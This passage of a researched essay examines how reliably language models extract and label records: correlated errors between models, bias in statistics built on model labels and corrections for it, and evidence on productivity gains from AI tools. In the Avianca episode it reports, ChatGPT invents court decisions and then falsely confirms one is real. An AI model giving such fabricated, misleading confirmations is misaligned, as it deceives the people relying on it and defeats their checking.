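Typing everything twice worked well in Barchard and Pace's experiment because two typists, or one typist on two occasions, rarely make the same slip. A second entry doubles the labour for people, but a second model costs only a few cents, so two models could extract every record and a person could check only the disagreements. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

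Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If one model is wrong with probability *p*₁, the other with probability *p*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the extracting model gets 10% of fields wrong, the checking model gets 5% wrong, and a person always finds the right answer when the two disagree.

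| Correlation of errors | Both models wrong | Share of the extractor's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 50% |

The models' accuracy is the same in every row. A firm could not tell from accuracy alone whether the second model was an excellent or a mediocre reviewer.

The table assumes that two wrong answers always match. That is true of yes-or-no questions, but two models that misread an amount of money may well return different amounts, and then the firm would notice. Random slips will rarely match, so the firm would catch most of them. But if both models overlook the note about amendments, both will return 181,170, and the firm won't notice the error.

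Measured correlations between models' errors are high enough to matter. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 freely available models judge whether simple claims were true. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the correlation between errors was about 0.25, and two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. That share would be far lower for ordinary records, most of which are right, because half of the claims in such a test are false by design.

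Models also tend to pick the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote count doesn't show which one. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

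These tests did not involve extraction, but the orthopaedic study by Vivekanantha and colleagues did, and it shows a similar pattern. Not counting partly right answers, GPT-5.2 was wrong on about 24 of the 384 fields and Gemini 3 Pro on about 20. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about one field. They were both wrong on 15, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.67. The two models may have given different wrong answers on some of those 15 fields, and comparing the answers would still have flagged those errors. Even so, GPT-5.2 was right on only five of the 20 fields that Gemini got wrong.

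Pairing a model with a checker from a different company may do little to catch more errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with readings taken from inside the models instead of their written answers. With one kind of reading, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm would do better to choose the checker for its accuracy. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. An accurate checker can still be the better choice because it is wrong less often, but two accurate models catch fewer of each other's errors than one would expect from their accuracy alone.

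A person and a model may make a better pair, because they make errors for different reasons. People skip lines and leave fields empty, as in the councils' planning records, while models misapply a document's rules. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model and the human reviewers agreed on 92.4% of values, so a person would have had to resolve disagreements on about one value in 13. An office with a single clerk would get more accurate records this way but would not save any work.

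### When nobody checked

The best-known failures of review involve invented legal citations. In 2023 lawyers in New York filed a brief against the airline Avianca that cited six nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. This was about the weakest review possible, because the same system that made the error was used to check it. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

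Many lawyers have done the same since. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. In autumn 2025 he said that new cases had gone from about two a week to two or three a day, and by the end of the year the database had more than 600. It includes only cases that a court noticed, and it does not record how often lawyers use models without trouble, so it does not give an error rate.

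Consultants have had the same problem. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of its welfare compliance system, for which it had paid Deloitte about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague whose field he knew well. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government said the recommendations had not changed.

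The lawyers and consultants used models to draft new text, and the models invented citations. In extraction, every value should come from a page the reviewer has, so an invented value is easier to expose. These cases are therefore not evidence that models are bad at filling in schemas.

Court filings that cite fake decisions generated by language models weaken the argument that these models are valuable without general intelligence, because that argument relies on people finding errors. Looking up a court decision takes a minute or two, and a lawyer who cites a fake one risks a fine and public embarrassment. If some lawyers skip even this check, a firm can't assume that a clerk will carefully compare the four hundredth invoice of the day with its source. The firm has to make review quick and also make sure that it happens.

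### Whether human checking becomes the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this problem into a theory of the whole economy, comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating, but verification takes human time and experience, which are limited. As the gap between the two costs widens, firms can produce far more than people can check, so human checking, rather than intelligence, limits how much of the output is valuable.

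Under the theory, work that is cheap to automate is safe to hand over if verifying it is also affordable. If verification is too expensive, handing the work over is dangerous, because each firm has a reason to use the output anyway and leave part of the damage to others. The cost formula in the last section also leaves out that damage if *L* is only the firm's own loss. If a wrong record costs the customer £500 and the insurer £10, the insurer will skip a review that the combined loss would justify.

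Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. Experts learn their trade partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer people who could later spot a mistake. Senior staff turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements. Catalini and colleagues don't accept AI checking AI as a solution, because shared blind spots create false confidence. The correlations above support this last point.

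The theory has not been tested, and it is probably too pessimistic about extraction, because pointers, arithmetic checks and better confidence scores can also make checking less work. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely used AI products were ones whose output people could verify in seconds, and an extracted date with a pointer fits that description. Their theory applies better to long tasks by autonomous agents, where there may be no page to compare the result with. Within extraction, it applies best to values that depend on a document's own rules, since a reviewer has to follow the same rules to check them.

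Another reply is that many uses of records do not require checking each one. If an insurer only wants to know what share of its claims involve water damage, checking a few hundred may be enough, whether it has five thousand claims or five million.

### Errors that do not average out

A wrong record can ruin one customer's claim, and errors often do not cancel out in a total, even across many thousands of records.

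Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are for water damage. The water claims cost £3,000 on average and the others £2,000, a difference of £1,000. A model labels each claim as water or not, and gets 5% of each group wrong at random. It labels 140 claims as water, 95 correctly and 45 wrongly, and their average cost is £2,679. The other 860 include five water claims and cost £2,006 on average. The measured difference is therefore £673, about a third less than the true one.

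This is attenuation, the usual result of random error in an explanatory variable. The mislabelled claims make the two groups more alike, so the estimated difference between them is too small. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

Errors can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose the insurer gets 1,000 claims by letter and 1,000 by web form, and 10% of each are for water damage. The model labels the web forms perfectly, but on the scanned letters it mistakes a tenth of the other claims for water damage. It therefore finds 190 water claims among the letters and 100 among the web forms. The insurer would wrongly conclude that people who write letters are nearly twice as likely to have water damage, even though the model made only 90 errors in 2,000 claims, an accuracy of 95.5%.

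The second kind of error is more dangerous because it can go in either direction and nobody can see it in the labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, prove that accuracy alone does not protect against it. When the model's label is the outcome under study, the measured effect equals the true effect plus the relationship between the model's errors and the explanatory variable. In the example, the true effect is zero and that relationship is 9 percentage points, so the insurer measures an effect of 9 points. A model is safe for every possible question only if it reproduces the correct labels everywhere.

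They also show that the problem arises with real data. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for the company, using nine prompts, and then related the labels to share returns. The estimated relationship changed in size and even direction depending on the model and prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that minor changes of this sort could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points on typical tasks in business strategy research.

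### How often model labels lead to the wrong conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this problem. In the title, "hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels. The study covered 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The researchers tested each hypothesis twice, once with human labels and once with the models' labels, and compared the conclusions.

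The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, so always reporting no effect would also be wrong 50% of the time. The smallest models were therefore useless for this purpose. Missed effects were more common than invented ones. When a model found a real effect, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

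Careful prompting made little difference to the risk of error, and the task explained more of the variation in risk than the model's accuracy did. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology. Error rates were highest, near 70%, for results close to the usual threshold of statistical significance.

The results also show that a researcher could easily cheat by choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts. Doing so could have produced a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and a significant result in the opposite direction for 68.3% of the real effects.

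The 31% probably overstates the risk for ordinary extraction today. The models were of the GPT-4o generation and could write at most 20 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. Many of the tasks required judging tone or ideology, which reading a printed invoice total does not. The measure is also strict, because a trivial change in the data can flip a result near the threshold. However, the researchers removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which are presumably harder for models too. A good accuracy score does not show whether a conclusion is safe, and this seems the finding most likely to last.

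### Correcting a total from a hand-checked sample

To correct for the model's errors, people can label a random sample of the records, measure the errors in it, and subtract their effect from the result. In the insurer's case, staff might check 250 letters and 250 web forms. On average, they would find that the model had wrongly added water damage to 9% of the letters and none of the web forms. Subtracting these 9 points from the measured difference of 9 points leaves zero, the true difference.

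The insurer could also ignore the model's labels and compare only the 500 checked claims. That would also be correct on average, but less precise. In this example, the margin of error is about a third smaller when the insurer uses both the labels and the checked claims, because the labels cover all 2,000 claims and the sample is needed only to measure their errors.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them. Most uncorrected estimates were substantially biased, but the corrected ones were close to unbiased, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates were also more precise on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with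 as few as 125 human-labeled bills.

Two widely used methods build on this idea. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, can be written for a simple share as

corrected share = share in all the model's labels + average of (hand label − model label) in the sample.

For the letters, this gives 19% − 9% = 10%.

Design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues, is useful when some records deserve more checking than others. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, explain how it works. Software first makes a best guess *m* for every record from the models' labels and other data. People then find the correct label *h* for some of the records. In the simplest case, each record's corrected value is

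*m* + (*R*/*ρ*)(*h* − *m*),

where *R* is 1 if somebody checked the record and 0 if not, and *ρ* is the chance that the record had of being picked. If that chance was one in four, the correction counts four times, because the record stands in for three similar ones that nobody checked. The insurer could therefore check half of its blurred scans and a twentieth of its web forms, as long as it picked them at random and kept track of the chances. The method needs no assumption about how the model goes wrong.

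In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise keeping the sample used to measure the model's errors strictly apart from the examples used to write the prompt. Otherwise the model will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small. They also note that labelling everything by hand can be cheaper for a small project.

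Checking a sample is very economical for a large collection. The sample size depends on how precise the answer must be and hardly at all on the number of records, so the cost of checking per record falls towards zero as the collection grows. Rare categories need larger samples, and a new type of document needs a new sample. The correction also doesn't fix individual records. The insurer would know the true share of water claims, but the 90 wrong labels would still be in its files, so it could not safely use the labels to decide individual claims.

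Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about these corrections, which in their tests brought false effects down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels alone, false effects appeared about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Even 1,000 human labels left an overall risk of error of about 20%. These results are compatible with those of Ludwig and colleagues, who measured bias rather than statistical significance. A correction removes the false confidence that comes from treating the model's labels as facts, and the data often cannot settle the question once it is applied.

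### Corrections without a hand-checked sample

Sometimes a checked sample is too expensive, or experts disagree on the right labels. Collecting labels from more models does not solve this by itself. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about how models share errors, their answers alone cannot narrow down the true share. Even if ten models all agreed that 19% of letters involve water damage, the true figure could be anything from 0% to 100%.

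Outside knowledge of the model's accuracy narrows this down. Suppose the insurer knows from earlier work that the model recognises at least a share *a* of real water claims and correctly rejects at least a share *b* of the others. If the model labels a share *w* as water, the true share lies between

(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* and *w*/*a*.

With *w* = 19%, *a* = 95% and *b* = 88%, the true share is between 8% and 20%. That range includes the correct 10%, but it is too wide for the insurer to conclude much from the apparent difference between letters and web forms.

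Egami and Shin get a single estimate instead of a range by making a stronger assumption. Their method needs at least three sets of labels, for example from three models. It assumes that the models' errors are independent among texts with the same true label and the same known features, such as length and difficulty. The method then works out each model's error rate from the pattern of agreement among the three, and uses those rates to correct the result.

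In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, where the assumption held by construction, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the truth 94.8% of the time. Intervals based on a majority vote of the same three labels contained it 1.8% of the time, and those based on a vote of 15 labels 53.8%. The method did less well on real data, a set of 1,412 online complaints in China. Expert labels gave an effect of −1.04, while labels from single models gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39. The new method gave −0.84 without any expert labels, and design-based supervised learning gave −1.28 with 500 of them. Over repeated resampling, the new method's intervals contained the expert result 86% of the time instead of the intended 95%, so the assumption held only approximately.

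Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, deal with the shrinking of effects. The textbook formula says that random error multiplies an effect by

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the error).

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the true values, the measured effect is 80% of the real one. One correction method splits the data into separate parts and measures the same concept in each. The measurements should share the true value but not the noise, so each can be used to correct the other. In a reanalysis of a study of speeches in the German parliament, this method made most of the estimated effects of gendered language on other members' reactions 50% to 100% larger.

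This method works only if the errors in the separate parts are uncorrelated. Egami and Shin's main account also treats the model's average reading as the truth, so the method removes random noise but not consistent misreadings. It would help with the 5% of claims that a model mislabels at random, but not with the letters for which it repeatedly reports water damage that is not there. Because models share many mistakes, consistent misreadings are the main concern, and Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least a few expert labels when there is serious doubt that the errors are independent.

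## From faster tasks to more output

In the planning and medical tests that timed the whole job, people working with a model finished 1.3 to 2.7 times as fast as people working alone. A firm benefits from the time saved only if it produces more with the same staff or pays for fewer hours. Pass-through is the part of the time saved on a task that becomes more output or lower cost. Most of the evidence on pass-through comes from programming, because programmers started using language models early and software firms keep electronic logs of nearly every stage of the work.

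### How a saving gets lost

Suppose a claims team at an insurer spends 20% of its time entering letters into its system, and a model halves the time this takes. If a step takes a share *s* of all the work and becomes *k* times as fast, the team saves

*s* × (1 − 1/*k*) = 0.20 × (1 − 1/2) = 10%

of its time. Even if entry took no time at all, the team would save only 20%, because reading a letter into a database does nothing to speed up the other 80% of the work.

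The team may not get even the 10%. After a clerk enters a claim, an assessor decides it, and the assessors can decide 50 a day. If the clerks go from entering 50 claims a day to 100, the team still settles 50, and the backlog grows by 50 a day. To get more out of the model, the insurer would have to retrain some clerks as assessors, which might also require a new contract.

Output can also fall if the records produced faster contain more mistakes. If the assessors spend a tenth of their day sending faulty records back, they decide 45 claims a day instead of 50.

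Workers also spend some of the time they save on things the firm doesn't sell. A clerk who finishes 40 minutes early may write more careful letters, take a course or have a longer lunch. Wages stay the same, so neither output nor cost changes. Demand can limit output too, since an insurer can't settle more claims than its customers make. Once it has cleared any backlog, faster work can't increase output, and it lowers costs only if the insurer pays for fewer hours.

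### The early trials

The best-known trials of language models at work used models from 2020 to 2023. They are too old to show what models can do now, but they are still useful for seeing what a trial measures.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own lines of work, such as press releases and delicate emails. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. They took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Each task stood alone, and no colleague or customer depended on the result, so the trial measures the speedup on a single step but doesn't measure its pass-through to output.

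For *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced, group by group, a tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents became both faster and better, while the best ones gained a little speed and lost a little quality. A resolved problem is a finished product, so this result is closer to a measure of a firm's output, and stronger evidence, than a trial of writing. But faster agents don't increase the number of problems customers have, so the employer would profit mainly by paying for fewer hours.

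Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On 18 tasks such as inventing and marketing a new product, consultants with the model completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and got ratings about 40% higher than those without it. The researchers designed another task to mislead the model, in which consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet suggested the wrong answer unless it was read together with details in the interview notes. About 84% of consultants without the model got the task right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with it.

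That last task is somewhat like the fund report in which a note on page 2 changes the meaning of a table on page 5. Tasks that suited the model and tasks that didn't looked about equally hard to the people doing them, so a consultancy could not simply tell its staff to use the model only where it helps. Over a whole job, mistakes on unsuitable tasks would cancel some of the gains on suitable ones.

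### METR's trials with experienced programmers

Many studies of programming count lines of code or finished pieces of work. Both can go up without anyone achieving more, since a model may write wordier code and a programmer may split one job into three. To avoid this, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, fixed the tasks first. They worked at METR and recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the large public software projects they were working on. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used a code editor called Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

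*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

AI made the programmers take 19% longer, so a two-hour task would take nearly two hours and 25 minutes. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

The conditions made it hard for the tools to help, because the programmers knew their code very well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not carry over to all programming or to later models. The more lasting lesson is that self-reports can be unreliable, since people who had just done the work were wrong about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down.

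In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it estimated that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). One review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a change from 19% more time to 18% less.

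METR itself distrusts the new figures, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those who did join admitted holding back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long tasks took. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

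In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the published data to gauge what the missing tasks might have added. The average speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. The missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the average, though the data include no tasks like the 20-hour one.

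A newer design avoids the refusals by giving every participant a model, assigned at random. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares one model with another, it can't measure the gain over working without one. It also covers only one task, and a faster program helps a firm only if slow programs were delaying its work.

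### From written code to released software

GitHub is the main site where programmers store and share code. A programmer saves a set of changes as a "commit", then submits a "pull request" asking colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. The project occasionally publishes a release for people to use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gain from AI tools through these stages. It compares more than 100,000 programmers, before and after they took up AI tools, with similar programmers from the same week a year earlier.

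The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The combined effect of taking up all three was:

| Stage | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A programmer may take up a tool at the start of a busy period, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway. The researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same test on tools without AI, which reduces the problem but can't remove it. The decline from one stage to the next is probably more trustworthy than any single number in the table, since a busy period should raise the numbers at every stage. The release count at the bottom of the table also ignores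 how much each release contains, so a release with twice as many new features still counts as one.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a production model in which each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. To see what that means, take a single stage with incoming code *X* and human effort *H*, and suppose for illustration that both have equal weight:

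output = (½·*X*⁻³ + ½·*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 is calculated from the elasticity of 0.25 as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The first doubling gives most of the possible gain, so to raise output much further, the firm needs more human effort or tools that replace some of it.

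A simple calculation gives a similar result. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at 25% to 35% of the work of making software. If the share is 30% and the model does all of it instantly, the same staff can make at most 43% more software (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43), unless the tools also speed up the other steps.

More software also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in the use of new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take a while to find the good ones; the data don't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that firms write for their own use, where much of the commercial benefit could be.

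### What happened in 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on pass-through, because it covers both the code and the finished work of the same companies. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, and include about 300 million work events, 700,000 workers and 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code on GitHub, tasks in the planning tool Jira and meetings in Google Calendar. Separate records show when each firm started to use AI.

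Firms adopted the tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that had not. This design, a staggered difference-in-differences, gives the right answer if the early adopters would otherwise have developed like the late ones. That assumption would fail if firms bought AI just as they were about to grow. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with growth. This is plausible, but the adoption dates were not randomly assigned.

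They distinguish assistants, which suggest code as a person types, from agents, which carry out longer tasks partly on their own.

| Outcome | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant |

A task counts as finished only when the code is in use. For agents, the data rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. Finished work therefore rose at most about 40% as much as lines of code, which rose 30%, and at most about 52% as much as pull requests. Both ratios may be much lower, since the data are also consistent with no increase in finished work.

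Firms with agents do not seem to take on bigger tasks, which would be a gain that counting tasks misses. Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average. The gain did not show up as lower labour costs either. Total employment at firms with agents did not change measurably, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is too rough to be of much use, because it is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

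Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. The higher revision rate suggests that the code was worse, or at least harder to approve, and not only that more of it was arriving. Adding reviewers could help with the volume but wouldn't fix the code itself. A more favourable explanation is that reviewers look harder at code when they know a machine wrote it. In that case, some of the extra review time would lead to better software, which a count of finished tasks doesn't measure.

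The 30% is probably lower than the effect on people who use agents, because it averages over everyone in a firm that bought them. This does not affect the comparison much, because the 12% limit applies to the same firms. A more serious limitation is that many firms can have had agents for only a few months by March 2026, so they had little time to change how they review code.

### Two companies that pushed hard

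Some firms use the tools far more heavily than the average. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one that told its programmers to double their output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per programmer, and the number of pull requests per programmer nearly doubled. AI use explains part of this increase; its effect averaged about 42% and grew as people gained experience. The share of pull requests that colleagues accepted fell from 91% to 85%. At those rates, a team that went from submitting 100 pull requests to 200 would have 30 rejected instead of 9, and somebody has to read each one before rejecting it.

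Figures from Faros, another company that sells tracking software, show the same strain more widely. According to *Vibe Coding*, by May 2026 the 22,000 programmers in Faros's panel had kept their individual gains, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains.

Anthropic is the most favourable case so far. It reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that research output does not grow in proportion to code, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that each researcher's output has still more than doubled, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

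METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

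Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much code but make perhaps twice as much progress. That is still a very large gain for a firm, so even a low pass-through rate can bring a big gain when the saving on the task is large enough. Few insurers have the advantages of Anthropic's staff, who build the tools, get the strongest models first and work towards goals that a computer can score.

### What workers and executives report

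Outside software, researchers rarely have logs, so they survey workers. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter, such as accounting, teaching and programming. The economists also matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour a week. But the economists found no effect on recorded earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects of more than about 1%.

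This is good evidence that chatbots had not changed Danish pay by 2024. It's weaker evidence about output, because a workplace can get more done without paying anyone more. The evidence is also limited to the models of 2023 and 2024.

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, most often to generate text. Processing data with machine learning, the category closest to extraction, was the third most common use. Yet 89% of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

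If those shares include firms that do not use AI, they make the results look slightly more disappointing than they are among firms that do. But even if all 11% of firms that reported some effect on productivity were users, they would make up only about 16% of users.

The same executives expect more from the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4% on average, output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. So about half of the productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%. US employees who were asked the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

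Britain's official survey looks more positive. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of businesses were using AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Half of the users reported a modest increase in overall productivity. Costs had fallen for 24% and risen for 9%, while 64% had seen no immediate financial effect. Only 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations.

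In the previous wave, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), 56% of firms using AI reported higher productivity in interviews from early 2025. The later fall to about half does not mean that AI became less useful, because twice as many firms were using it and the newcomers had less experience and perhaps less suitable work. The share of all businesses reporting a gain rose from about 9% (56% of 16%) to about 16% (half of 32%).

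The two surveys also disagree on how many firms use AI at all. Yotzov and colleagues note that estimates in recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on which firms researchers ask and how they word the question. The Office for National Statistics reports that use among British firms with ten or more staff rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026. The law firm CMS reports in *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026) that the number of AI technologies per firm hardly changed over that time, which suggests that many firms bought a chatbot and then adopted no other AI tools.

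### What an executive can know

Half of British users see a productivity gain while nine in ten executives in four countries see none, partly because they were answering different questions. The British interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, who is well placed to see whether staff work faster and may have chosen the tools. Yotzov and colleagues mostly reached chief executives and finance directors and defined productivity as sales per employee.

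Both answers can be true of the same firm, and DSIT's figures for 2025 suggest that they often are. 56% of users said their employees had become more productive, but only 12% said their revenue had risen. So at least three quarters of the firms that reported more productive staff did not report higher revenue. Revenue figures don't show savings from lower costs, but few firms in either country's data seem to have cut staff.

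Executives know what they spend on AI and whether they dismissed people or left posts empty because of it, since they made those decisions. Their answers about employment are therefore probably more reliable than their answers about productivity.

Managers can't observe how their firm would have done without AI. A firm with 100 employees and sales of £20 million has sales of £200,000 per employee. If AI raised output by 1%, that figure would go up by £2,000. A single large order or a small change in prices would hide the increase, and the finance director would reasonably report no effect. If every firm in a trade gets faster and competition forces them all to charge less, customers also gain while sales per employee stay flat.

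Executives would surely have noticed gains of 10% or more, so the "no effect" reported by nine in ten of them is strong evidence that such gains are not common. It is hardly any evidence against a gain of 1%, which is about what one should expect. If staff save 3% of their time, like the Danish users, and 40% of that time turns into output, the highest share consistent with Chen and Stratton's figures for lines of code, output rises by 1.2%.

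The forecast of 1.4% deserves less confidence. Yotzov and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee the effects of AI across the whole economy, but that executives at least know their own part of it. That is a fair reason to ask them, but the programmers in METR's trial also knew their own work, and they were wrong about a task they had just finished. The executives' forecast could also be too low, since they themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and answered before the stronger models of 2026 came out.

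### Why the gains shrink

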